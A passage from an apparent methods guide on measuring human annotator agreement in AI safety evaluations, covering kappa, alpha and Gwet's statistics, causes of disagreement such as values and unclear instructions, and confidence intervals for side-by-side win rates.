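For Cohen's kappa, the best known of them, *p*ₑ is calculated from how often each annotator used each label. Suppose one annotator labels 70% of responses safe and another labels 60% safe. If their labels were unrelated, both would say "safe" on 42% of responses (0.7 × 0.6) and "unsafe" on 12% (0.3 × 0.4), so they would agree on 54% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.54) ÷ (1 − 0.54) = 0.57.

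Cohen's kappa works for two annotators. Other designs need other statistics:

| Statistic | Annotators | Missing votes | Partial credit for near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Any number | Allowed | No |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Not allowed | Only in a weighted version |
| Fleiss' kappa | The same number for every item | Not allowed | No |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number | Allowed | Yes |
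| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more | Allowed in later versions | No |
| Gwet's AC2 | Two or more | Allowed | Yes |

Fleiss' kappa pools everyone's labels to estimate chance agreement, so different people can judge different items. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be used when ratings are on an ordered scale or when some are missing. *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (2025) uses alpha for both reasons to measure agreement among five experts who rated models' analyses of financial reports.

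On an ordered scale, a measure of agreement should give partial credit for ratings that are close. For example, two annotators who rate a response 2 and 3 for safety disagree less than two who rate it 0 and 3. Side-by-side votes are also ordered, because a tie lies between a win and a loss. The standard forms of Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa count all of these disagreements equally.

### When nearly every response is safe

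Suppose two annotators label 100 responses as safe or unsafe and agree on 92 of them. Of the remaining eight, the first annotator labels four unsafe and the second labels the other four unsafe. The table shows two sets of responses that fit this description.

| | Mostly safe responses | Half safe, half unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators say safe | 90 | 46 |
| Both say unsafe | 2 | 46 |
| They disagree | 8 | 8 |
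| Percentage agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Chance agreement for kappa | 88.7% | 50% |
| **Cohen's kappa** | **0.29** | **0.84** |
| Chance agreement for AC1 | 11.3% | 50% |
| **Gwet's AC1** | **0.91** | **0.84** |

In the mostly safe set, each annotator labels 94 responses safe and 6 unsafe. Two people who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on 88.7% of responses (0.94² + 0.06²). The annotators can exceed this chance agreement only slightly, so kappa is low.

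Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, argued that this gets chance wrong. Annotators who know the answer aren't agreeing by luck, however common the answer is. Luck comes in only when at least one of them guesses, and with two labels a guess matches the other person's answer about half the time. Nobody can observe how often annotators guess, so Gwet estimated it as 4*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average share of items given one of the labels. Halving this gives the chance term for AC1:

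*p*ₑ = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

In the mostly safe set, *p* is 0.06 for "unsafe", *p*ₑ is 0.113, and AC1 is (0.92 − 0.113) ÷ (1 − 0.113) = 0.91. With more than two labels, *p*ₑ is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over all the labels, divided by the number of labels minus one.

The estimate of guessing is rough. When half the labels are "unsafe", it implies that guessing affects every item, but two annotators who made no mistakes would produce the same split if half the responses were unsafe.

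Most responses in safety data are usually safe, because researchers tend to test models that have already had safety training. In the OpenAI study of safe completions, for example, reviewers rated at least 85% of every model's responses safe. When Kumar and colleagues checked their automated judge against people, they avoided this imbalance by drawing 100 responses that the judge had labelled safe and 100 that it had labelled unsafe. Agreement on such a sample is easier to interpret, but it may not match agreement on the responses a model normally gives.

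Any label that fits nearly everything also lowers kappa. *MME-Safety* (2026), a safety test for models that handle images, compared an automated judge's labels with the consensus of human annotators. Kappa averaged 0.790 across the labels that described responses, but was only 0.630 for relevance, despite high percentage agreement. The paper attributes this to most responses being relevant.

### Why neither number is enough

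The low kappa in the example reflects a real problem that the AC1 of 0.91 does not show. Each annotator labelled six responses unsafe, but only two responses were in both sets, so when one annotator labelled a response unsafe, the other agreed only a third of the time. Xie (2013) argues that AC1 is the better choice for labels without an order, though Vach and Gerke (2023) have since questioned whether it can replace kappa.

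In Gwet's own, more extreme example, two raters classify 125 people as "plus" or "minus". They agree on 118 pluses and disagree on the other seven people, so they never agree on a minus. A statistic closely related to kappa comes out at −0.03, which Gwet considers absurd when the raters agree on 94% of cases. AC1 is 0.94. But if "minus" meant "unsafe", the annotators would have flagged seven cases between them without agreeing on any, which should worry a safety researcher.

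Gwet's formulas also show what happens when the same annotators label different responses. Suppose two annotators each label 95% of safe responses and 95% of unsafe responses correctly, and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 90.5% of responses in every row of this table.

| Responses that are really unsafe | Kappa | AC1 | "Unsafe" labels that the other annotator confirms |
|---|---|---|---|
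| 50% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 91% |
| 5% | 0.45 | 0.89 | 50% |
| 1% | 0.14 | 0.89 | 19% |

When unsafe responses become very rare, kappa falls even if both annotators are as careful as before, so it is a poor measure of their skill. It falls because most "unsafe" labels are then mistakes about safe responses. AC1 hardly changes and is a better measure of how often the annotators agree overall, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to count unsafe responses.

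With two annotators and two labels, researchers can avoid choosing an agreement statistic by publishing how many responses both annotators called safe, how many both called unsafe, and how many only one called unsafe. Readers can then calculate any statistic they like.

### Three statistics for the same ratings

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) reports exact agreement, alpha and AC2 together. Professional testers wrote 726 prompts designed to provoke harmful responses from eight models that handle text and images. Annotators who didn't know which model they were reading rated the responses from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), giving 82,256 ratings. Even with these prompts, two-thirds of the ratings were 1. The table shows five of the models.

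| Model | Exact agreement | Alpha | AC2 | Rated "not at all harmful" | Flat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.3% | 0.936 | 0.948 | 80.8% | 62.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.360 | 0.962 | 80.9% | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 64.5% | 0.280 | 0.964 | 89.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5 | 61.7% | 0.276 | 0.928 | 73.4% | 0.4% |
| Pixtral 12B | 45.7% | 0.691 | 0.773 | 37.6% | 2.1% |

(The last two columns are shares of all ratings, and the flat refusals are included in the column before.)

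Annotators agreed much more about Pixtral 12B than about Claude Sonnet 3.5 according to alpha, but much less according to AC2 and exact agreement. The choice of measure could therefore reverse the conclusion of a paper that reported only one of the three.

Ford and colleagues explain that annotators who disagreed about the Claude models and GPT-5 mostly chose neighbouring ratings, such as 1 and 2, for which AC2 gives partial credit. The skew of the ratings is probably at least as important. Claude Sonnet 3.5's ratings are nearly all at the bottom of the scale, whereas Pixtral 12B's are spread over the whole scale, which leaves room for agreement beyond chance.

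GPT-4o looks like an exception because its alpha is 0.936 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's is 0.360, even though their shares of harmless ratings are almost the same. The calculation probably treated flat refusals as a separate rating below 1, as the study's charts of disagreement do. GPT-4o's ratings would then fall into two large groups, refusals and everything else, that annotators could easily tell apart. The exact agreement for Claude Sonnet 3.5 supports this explanation. If 89.3% of its ratings were simply 1, with no separate rating for refusals, pairs of annotators could differ on at most about 21% of responses, but the table implies that they differed on about 36%.

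Pooling several models can also make agreement look better. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), a report on the first phase of the same project, gave an overall alpha of about 0.80 for four models. It reported notably lower agreement for Claude Sonnet 3.5, whose alpha the later paper put at 0.280. Van Doren and Ford thought that Claude's flat refusals had lowered its agreement, but GPT-4o refused almost five times as often and had the highest alpha. Pooling a very safe model with a very harmful one spreads out the ratings, so annotators' agreement on the obvious difference between the models raises alpha. Researchers comparing models' safety should therefore report agreement on absolute ratings separately for the safety-tuned model and the baseline.

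### Agreeing on labels and agreeing on comparisons

A strict annotator and a lenient one can disagree about whether a response is safe and still agree about which of two responses is safer. They would also agree on the labels for two polite refusals to help a burglar, but might have to choose at random if asked which refusal was safer.

In *BeaverTails* (2023), a large dataset of crowdworkers' safety judgements, annotators agreed on 81.68% of safe-or-unsafe labels but on only 60.91% of choices about which response was less harmful. The labels were 55% "unsafe" and 45% "safe", which is too even a split for skew to explain the difference. Chance agreement is about 50% for both questions, assuming that the comparison was a choice between two responses. Corrected for chance, agreement is about 0.63 for labels and 0.22 for comparisons.

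Annotators can also agree more when they compare responses directly than when they score each one separately. In *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (2024), crowdworkers judged how well responses about vaccines were tailored to an opinion the reader already held. They agreed 57.3% of the time when comparing two responses, with the option to call them equal, and 44.2% of the time when scoring each response separately. The separate scores used a scale, which allows more ways to disagree than a choice between safe and unsafe. The researchers also attribute the lower agreement to ties, which made up 19.5% of pairs with separate scoring and 8.5% with direct comparison.

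High agreement on labels is no evidence that the votes behind a win rate are reliable. Researchers need to calculate agreement on the votes themselves, and the result depends on whether annotators could declare a tie.

Suppose two annotators compare 100 pairs of responses for safety. In 40 pairs, one response is clearly safer, and the annotators agree on all of them. In the other 60, the responses are almost identical. If the annotators have to pick a winner, they guess on those 60 and agree on about 30, so their agreement is about 70%. If they can call a tie and both do so on all 60, agreement rises to 100%. But if one calls 60 ties while the other always picks a winner based on tiny differences, agreement falls to 40%. The annotators see the same differences in safety in all three cases. They differ only in how small a difference they think justifies picking a winner, which researchers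 can settle in the instructions.

Ties can also create skew. If both models refuse nearly every prompt, nearly every vote will be a tie, and kappa will be low for the same reason as in the mostly safe set. It helps to report how often annotators chose opposite winners, which is a more serious disagreement than when only one of them calls a tie.

Gwet's AC1 and AC2 statistics have been used for side-by-side comparisons since at least 2023, when Meta published *Llama 2*, a report on its models of that name. Three annotators independently judged each pair of responses on a seven-point scale. The researchers chose AC1 and AC2 because they found them the most stable across different kinds of measurement. For helpfulness, AC2 ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, depending on the models compared. These scores are far from perfect agreement, even though AC2 gives partial credit for near misses. Some of the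 range may reflect the models rather than the annotators, because two models of similar quality give annotators harder choices than two very different ones.

### A kappa of 0.31 and a kappa of 0.78

*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) studied how language models treat people with disabilities. Four annotators with relevant personal experience labelled 525 responses from three models as harmful or safe, with two annotators per response. Because the pairs of annotators varied, the researchers reported an average Cohen's kappa, which was 0.31, with individual values from 0.10 to 0.72.

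The published counts show that skew explains only part of this. The annotators agreed on 382 responses, calling about 67 harmful and 315 safe, and disagreed on 143, more than a quarter of the total. Percentage agreement was therefore 73%, and AC1 would be about 0.55. If harmful and safe labels had been equally common, the same percentage agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.46. When one annotator called a response harmful, the other agreed about half the time.

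Agreement was weakest on responses that might express pity for disabled people or glorify them, where kappa was 0.09. That figure is imprecise because it comes from 33 responses to only 11 prompts about this kind of harm. The four annotators agreed more when they all rated how harmful the prompts were, with an alpha of 0.632.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, got a much higher kappa of 0.781. Two experts judged 158 outputs from AI agents operating a phone at risky moments, such as when an app asked for payment. They classified each output as a safe action, an unsafe action or a failure to do anything useful, and agreed on 86.1% of them.

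Some of the gap between the two studies' kappas comes from how the labels were distributed. Responses were spread across Tang and colleagues' three labels evenly enough that chance agreement was only about 37%, compared with about 61% in DisaBench. Tang and colleagues' experts agreed on 86.1% of responses, which would have given a kappa of about 0.64 at DisaBench's level of chance agreement. The rest of the gap is a real difference in agreement, and the task probably explains much of it. The experts had a protocol that set out what the agent could do without asking the user. Whether an agent paid without permission is clear-cut, but people can reasonably disagree about whether a sympathetic sentence is insulting. The two kappas therefore don't show that DisaBench's annotators were less careful.

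### Before anyone compares notes

These statistics mean little unless annotators judge independently. If two people disagree on 20 responses and talk until they settle all of them, their agreement will be 100%, even if one of them only gave in to the other.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports agreement before and after a discussion. Four of the paper's authors scored 100 responses from 1 to 5 for how badly they broke OpenAI's rules on harmful use. Fleiss' kappa was 0.607. After the annotators met to discuss seven responses on which their scores were far apart, kappa was 0.706.

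The better figure is 0.607, because it estimates how well another group with the same instructions might agree on new responses. The 0.706 includes scores that the annotators changed after hearing one another's reasons. They had also read an automated judge's reasoning, which helped them settle three of the seven disputes. This made their later scores even less independent, because two people who accept the same explanation will agree even if it is wrong.

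The annotators may have changed other scores as well. Settling their disagreements on seven out of 100 responses can raise percentage agreement by at most seven points, but if they used all five scores about equally often, the rise in kappa would require an increase of about eight points in percentage agreement.

Discussion is still useful because it can show that an instruction is ambiguous or that an annotator missed a dangerous step in a long answer. Researchers can then fix the instructions and have the annotators judge a new set of responses separately, to test fairly whether agreement has improved. They can also use discussion or an adjudicator to decide the final labels, as long as they calculate agreement first. Tang and colleagues calculated agreement from the two experts' independent labels before a third expert settled the disputes.

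### "Moderate" and "substantial" agreement

The 2023 fine-tuning study calls its kappa of 0.607 "substantial". This word and similar ones used in many papers come from a scale in Landis and Koch (1977), *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, shown on the left of this table. On the right is a later version by the statistician Douglas Altman, as given in *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, teaching notes from the University of York.

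| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Altman |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81–1 | Almost perfect | Very good |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial | Good |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate | Moderate |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair | Fair |
| 0–0.20 | Slight | Poor |
| Below 0 | Poor | – |

Landis and Koch called the boundaries "clearly arbitrary" and did not base them on evidence about how much agreement a study needs. The boundaries were benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists reviewed patients' records for multiple sclerosis. The neurologists chose the same one of four diagnoses for 43% of the patients from Winnipeg and 48% of those from New Orleans. Their kappas work out at about 0.21 and 0.30, which both count as "fair" agreement even though the neurologists disagreed about more than half of the patients in each group.

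Words like "fair" and "almost perfect" are even less suitable for other statistics. In the mostly safe set, kappa is 0.29 and AC1 is 0.91, so agreement on the same 100 pairs of labels would be "fair" by kappa but "almost perfect" by AC1.

Small samples make the labels even less certain. Tang and colleagues also had their experts judge 40 borderline outputs, and kappa was 0.748, which counts as "substantial". But the 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values given the sample size, ran from 0.570 to 0.910, so the true figure could be "moderate" or "almost perfect".

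According to the York notes, what counts as good agreement depends on what the judgements are for. A kappa of 0.5 may be enough to show that one model is much safer than another on average, since many of the annotators' errors will cancel out. But judgements with that level of agreement would be a poor basis for deciding whether a particular response is safe to show to a child.

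## What does it mean when annotators disagree about safety?

Suppose a user asks how to open a locked bathroom door from the outside. One model explains how to turn the lock with a coin, and the other asks who is inside before helping. Two annotators disagree about which response is safer.

When two annotators disagree about whether a response explaining how to open a locked door is safe, one of them may have clicked the wrong button. The instructions may not have said whether a small risk of misuse counts as harm. The annotators may have assumed different situations, one picturing a toddler stuck inside and the other someone hiding from a violent partner. Or both may have pictured a sulking teenager and disagreed about whether a parent should open the door. Expertise matters too, since a social worker might think of dangers that most people wouldn't.

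These disagreements look the same in an agreement statistic, but they need different remedies. More training, for example, won't resolve a disagreement between two people who both understand the question but disagree about the answer. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) recommends better training and quality control for mistakes, clearer wording for ambiguous policies, and deliberation about whose views to include when people hold different values.

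### Telling the causes apart

Researchers can test for each cause by changing one thing at a time.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Show annotators some of the same pairs again later | They contradict their own earlier votes |
| Unclear instructions | Settle the disputed point, then give new pairs to new annotators | Agreement rises |
| Missing context | Add who is asking and why | Agreement rises once everyone has the same story |
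| Values or expertise | Repeat the vote after dealing with the other causes | The same people keep disagreeing in the same way |

These results need careful interpretation because people can follow a rule they think is wrong. A clearer instruction can therefore raise agreement even when annotators originally disagreed over values. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that unclear policies and differences in values are hard to separate, because clarifying a policy often means choosing between values.

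Repeating votes costs money, so researchers often look for indirect signs of carelessness instead. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, flagged people who worked unusually fast or slowly, gave the same answer repeatedly, or disagreed with others unusually often. They inspected the answers by hand before removing anyone. The inspection matters because someone with a sincere but unusual view will also disagree with others often.

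Written explanations can also help distinguish sincere disagreement from error. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), a study of how well models suit Arabic-speaking users, examined its 50 most disputed items, on which native Arabic speakers had given the same response both the lowest and the highest score for cultural appropriateness. The researchers counted a rating as an error if the annotator's explanation didn't support it, and found only a few. Most of these disagreements were therefore probably sincere, although people don't always know or report the real reasons for their decisions.

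Researchers can find out whether context is missing by asking annotators what they assumed. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) picked prompts that were hard for an automatic classifier to label. Annotators wrote one sentence about what the user was trying to achieve, then judged how harmful the prompt was. Their agreement on whether prompts were safe or harmful had a kappa of 0.55. In a side-by-side study, researchers could use such sentences to check whether two people who disagreed about the bathroom door had pictured the same person behind it.

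### A hundred opinions on each conversation

Three to five annotators per item is typical, which is too few to show how opinion divides. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) used far more in *DICES Dataset*. In the part that later researchers have used most, 123 people in the United States judged the same 350 conversations between a chatbot and users who were trying to provoke it. Removing 19 people for low-quality work left 104.

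The annotators rated the chatbot's last reply without comparing it with another. They answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a single "yes" made the overall rating unsafe. About 60% of the overall ratings were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, report a Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between annotators, of only 0.241.

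The scoring rule may have lowered agreement, because a single "yes" to any of the 16 questions marks a reply as unsafe. An annotator who wrongly answers "yes" to 2% of questions at random would rate 28% of safe replies as unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to separate sincere differences in belief from errors and poor task design.

Trust and safety experts also labelled the conversations, and their labels differed from the crowd's majority vote on 34% of them. On 30%, the experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe. The experts write rating guidelines for a living, so they may have noticed real dangers that the crowd missed, or they may have applied a stricter policy.

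One conversation shows how much the choice of annotators can affect a safety rating. The user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Homan and colleagues report that 61 of the 104 annotators called the conversation unsafe, with rates of 70% among the 23 Black annotators and 36% among the 25 White annotators. If researchers hired three people at random from a large pool with the Black annotators' rate, at least two of them would say "unsafe" about 78% of the time. With the White annotators' rate, that figure would be about 30%.

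Differences this large were not typical. Homan and colleagues analysed the full dataset, with 252 annotators from the United States and India, and found that race and gender mattered most in combination, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. They also found Indigenous annotators especially sensitive to the severity of harm, but only ten people identified as Indigenous. In *GRASP* (2023), Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the annotators' demographic labels to see how often chance alone would produce differences as large as the real ones, and found that it rarely did for some groups.

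In later analyses, demographics look less useful for explaining who disagrees. *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) measured how closely each annotator's ratings agreed with GPT-4's. This agreement varied about as much among people of the same race and gender as among annotators generally, and there were too few data to show whether any group's ratings were closer to GPT-4's than another's. Xu and colleagues found a weaker link between demographics and ratings in DICES than in data on politeness, toxicity and other subjects.

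*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) reached a similar result with several datasets. Demographics helped predict ratings in most of them, but on average accounted for only about 5% of the variation between annotators in how readily they call things unsafe in general. Two groups could be equally strict overall and still disagree sharply about the lynching tree.

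Some of the disagreement in DICES comes from how annotators understood the task. Oesterling and colleagues fitted simple rules to each annotator's votes, then compared them with rules fitted to the experts' labels. Some annotators had apparently rated a conversation unsafe because of what the user said, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic.

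Oesterling and colleagues classify the confusion between user and chatbot as a failure to follow the task, and the other two patterns as gaps in the policy. The wording of the questions may also have contributed to the confusion. The screen highlighted the chatbot's last reply, but according to Aroyo and colleagues' description, annotators were asked whether "the conversation" contained harmful content, bias or misinformation.

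Despite this disagreement, the group's average was stable. Movva and colleagues split 112 of the annotators into two random halves, and the share calling a conversation unsafe in one half correlated at 0.95 with the share in the other. The average of three random annotators correlated at 0.72 with the full group's average, so three people give only a rough idea of what a larger group would think. The stable average doesn't show why individuals disagreed, because averaging over 56 people evens out both careless clicks and sincere differences of opinion.

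### How traits and prompts interact

In *PLURIHARMS* (January 2026), Li, Mire and colleagues set out to study disagreement directly. They had a language model rewrite thousands of prompts at 11 levels of harm. In one example, the mildest version asks how a lock works, the middle one how to open a lock with household items, and the most harmful how to pick a house lock without leaving a trace. They then selected 150 prompts, mostly from the middle of the range, where they expected people to disagree.

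A hundred people in the United States used their own values to rate the harmfulness of every prompt from 0 to 100. They saw only the prompts and imagined that an AI assistant had answered helpfully. They also answered questions about their background, morals, empathy and familiarity with AI. The researchers excluded another eight people who failed attention checks. The remaining hundred were evidently paying attention, since they gave clearly harmful test prompts an average of 92 and clearly harmless ones an average of 7.

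The content of the prompt mattered far more than who rated it. Features such as criminal activity or harm to children explained about 27% of the variation in ratings. Annotators' traits explained about 2%, or 7% when the researchers included combinations of traits, such as education and concern for others. People with more experience of online abuse gave higher ratings on average, while men and people with more education or more liberal politics gave lower ones.

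Some traits also changed how much weight people gave to a particular harm. White, straight and more liberal participants each gave slightly more weight to harm to children, and older participants gave slightly less to psychological harm. The largest of these effects would move a rating by less than 2 points out of 100 when the participant is one standard deviation above average on the trait and the prompt is one standard deviation above average on the feature. The researchers could choose from hundreds of pairings of traits and features, so some of the weaker effects may be flukes.

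Measured traits such as age, politics and education had small effects, but people still differed from one another in consistent ways. Given a person's ratings of 100 prompts, GPT-4.1 predicted that person's ratings of new prompts with an average error of about 20 points. The error was about 25 points when it was given the group's average ratings of the same 100 prompts instead. Some of this consistency may just be a habit of using the high or low end of the scale, which would matter much less in a side-by-side vote.

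### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

If disagreement came mainly from ignorance, experts should agree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three certified psychiatrists who differed in specialism, theoretical approach and the patients they treated. Four language models each answered 90 invented mental-health prompts, on subjects from suicidal thoughts to ADHD. After a 90-minute practice session with the scales, the psychiatrists independently rated all 360 responses from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written each one.

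The table shows two measures of agreement. One, the intraclass correlation (ICC), is roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses. Jafari and colleagues treat an ICC below 0.40 as poor.

| Factor | ICC | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 |
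| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 |

Annotators disagreed most on responses about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts and least on those about ADHD, but the difference in disagreement between suicidal thoughts and ADHD was only 0.14 points on the five-point scale.

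In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Expert A asked first whether a response could hurt someone. Expert B cared most about whether it would encourage the person to seek help, since a safe but cold reply might drive them away. Expert C stressed cultural context. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement came from coherent but incompatible clinical frameworks, and that averaged ratings represent none of these frameworks.

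The best evidence for this is the boundaries factor, on which expert C gave 332 of the 360 responses a score of 2. C explained that a response earned a high score only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, which few did. Expert A was satisfied if a response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both standards are reasonable, and each psychiatrist seems to have applied their own consistently, even though C's scores might look careless by the checks used for DICES.

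Raters can produce a negative alpha just by differing in strictness. If one person gave every response a 4 and another gave every response a 2, alpha would be about −1, even though they never disagreed about which response was better. The negative alpha is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for Jafari and colleagues' interpretation that when one psychiatrist scored a response high, the others scored it low. The psychiatrists might agree much more in a side-by-side study, where strictness matters less.

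The account of expert C's overall outlook is also doubtful. Jafari and colleagues say that C saw more harm in the responses than the others did, because C gave the highest scores for severity and likelihood of harm, at about 4.7 and 4.8. But they also say that 5 is the best score on every factor, which would mean C saw the least harm.

The interviews don't rule out the other causes of disagreement either. Expert B pointed out that two raters might imagine different patients reading the same response, which is a problem of missing context. A sentence in the instructions could have settled whether a response must say that it comes from an AI. Each psychiatrist also rated each response only once, so nobody knows how often they would have contradicted themselves.

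Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training or discussion would help. They argue that experts might just learn to conform, and that settling a dispute over values requires someone to give up a defensible position. This is a good argument against treating an agreed rating as the truth. But a developer still has to decide whether its model will remind users that it is an AI, and it can then reasonably ask annotators to apply that decision.

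### Applying a policy or surveying opinion

Researchers can respond to disagreement by writing tighter guidelines, or they can keep the disagreement and report how the labels vary. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call these approaches prescriptive and descriptive in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They compared the two by having three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

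| Instructions | Percentage agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Use your personal judgement | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Detailed guidelines made a large difference, while a short definition was no better than personal judgement. Annotators in a side-by-side study who are asked only which response is "less harmful" are therefore probably giving their personal opinions.

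The rise from 0.20 to 0.78 shows only that members of the third group applied the same rules, not that they were better at recognising hate speech. High agreement under a policy supports a claim such as "by our policy, the safety-tuned model gave the safer response on 40% of prompts". A developer needs this kind of result to tell whether training has made its model follow the policy.

Personal judgements support a claim about opinion, such as "60% of these annotators' votes favoured the safety-tuned model". OpenAI wanted this kind of evidence when it withheld its safety policy from reviewers in the safe-completions study. Low agreement among personal judgements is part of the result, though some of it may still come from carelessness. To extend the claim from "these annotators" to the public, researchers need a representative sample. Röttger and colleagues estimate that this takes dozens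 or even hundreds of people per item, so three crowdworkers per prompt are too few.

Mixing the two approaches makes the result hard to interpret. If researchers give annotators a vague policy, then discuss disagreements until most disappear, the votes reflect neither a written rule nor independent opinions. Jafari and colleagues suggest that experts state their approach before they start rating, so that researchers can report ratings separately for each approach. For the boundaries factor, readers would see that nearly every response failed expert C's standard and that most might pass expert A's, which is more useful than an average of about 3.

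### What a majority vote hides

Suppose three annotators compare two models on ten prompts from wheelchair users planning trips. The safety-tuned model keeps advising the users not to travel alone. Annotators 1 and 2, who don't use wheelchairs, find this harmless or even sensible. Annotator 3, who does use one, thinks the advice teaches disabled people to stay at home, and votes against the safety-tuned model every time.

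| Prompts | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Tie | Tie | Loss | Tie |
| 7–10 | Win | Win | Loss | Win |

Under majority voting, the safety-tuned model wins 40% of the comparisons, ties 60% and loses none. Annotator 3 found it less safe on all ten prompts, but a reader of these results would think that no annotator had found a problem.

Averaging the votes gives 27% wins, 40% ties and 33% losses, so the net safety difference changes from 40 points in the model's favour to 7 points against it. But the average doesn't show that every losing vote came from the same person. Ten losing votes spread across the three annotators would give the same figures but look more like ordinary disagreement about close comparisons.

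In a larger study with different annotators for each prompt, the pattern is even easier to miss. If one person in ten shares annotator 3's view and three randomly chosen people rate each prompt, that view will be the majority view on about 3% of prompts and get at least one vote on about 27%.

Oesterling and colleagues looked for this effect in DICES by comparing the rules fitted to each demographic group with those fitted to the overall majority. For most groups, they found replies that the group considered unsafe but the majority considered safe. Their rules can only add reasons to call a reply unsafe, so the method would not have found groups more tolerant than the majority.

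Researchers can preserve a minority's judgement without letting it decide the result by publishing every vote with an anonymous annotator number and reporting how many prompts received at least one vote for a safety loss. They should also find out why someone keeps dissenting before treating that person as careless or perceptive. Annotator 3 might have confused the buttons for A and B, and showing a few of the pairs again with the responses swapped would help rule that out.

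## How much can fifty or a hundred comparisons show?

In the example from the section on win rates, a safety-tuned model won on 30 of 100 prompts, tied on 58 and lost on 12, for a net safety difference of 18 percentage points. Another 100 prompts would almost certainly have given a different figure. Researchers usually want to know how two models compare on all the requests of a certain kind that users might send, but they must infer this from the few that annotators had time to read.

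### Testing a lead of 30 to 12

If the two models were equally safe, each of the 42 untied prompts would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The sign test, also called the exact McNemar test, gives the probability that 42 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 12. The chance of 12 or fewer heads is 0.4%, and the chance of 12 or fewer tails is the same, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.008, well below the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The test leaves out ties because they favour neither model.

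The p-value doesn't show how large the true difference might be. For that, researchers calculate a 95% confidence interval. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a standard method, which works like this for side-by-side votes:

1. Score each prompt +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The average is 0.18.
2. Find the variance, which is the average squared score minus the square of the average: 0.42 − 0.18² = 0.388.
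3. Divide by the number of prompts and take the square root to get the standard error: √(0.388 ÷ 100) = 0.062.
4. Go 1.96 standard errors either side of the average: 0.18 ± 0.12.

The interval runs from about 6 to 30 points. If researchers repeated the study many times with new prompts, about 95% of intervals calculated this way should contain the true difference. So the safety-tuned model is very probably safer on prompts like these, but its lead could be modest or very large.

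Researchers who have separate safety scores for each model should subtract them prompt by prompt before doing this calculation. Some prompts are hard for every model, and subtracting removes much of the variation this causes. In Miller's example, where two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, subtracting reduces the variance by a third.

### The same lead with half the prompts

With 50 prompts and the same proportions, there would be 15 wins, 29 ties and 6 losses. The lead is still 18 points, but two standard methods give different results. The sign test now gives p = 0.078, which isn't significant, while the usual interval runs from just under 1 point to about 35, which would count as significant because it excludes zero.

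Much of the disagreement arises because votes come in whole numbers. With 21 untied prompts, the split can be 15 to 6 (p = 0.078) or 16 to 5 (p = 0.027), but nothing in between. A p-value below 0.05 therefore requires a split of at least 16 to 5. This makes the sign test stricter than intended, because when the models are equally safe it raises a false alarm only 2.7% of the time instead of 5%.

The usual interval is slightly too narrow. It approximates whole-number results with a smooth bell curve, and it calculates the variance from the observed lead of 18 points. If neither model had a true lead, the variance would be 0.42 instead of 0.388. An approximate test using 0.42 gives p = 0.0495.

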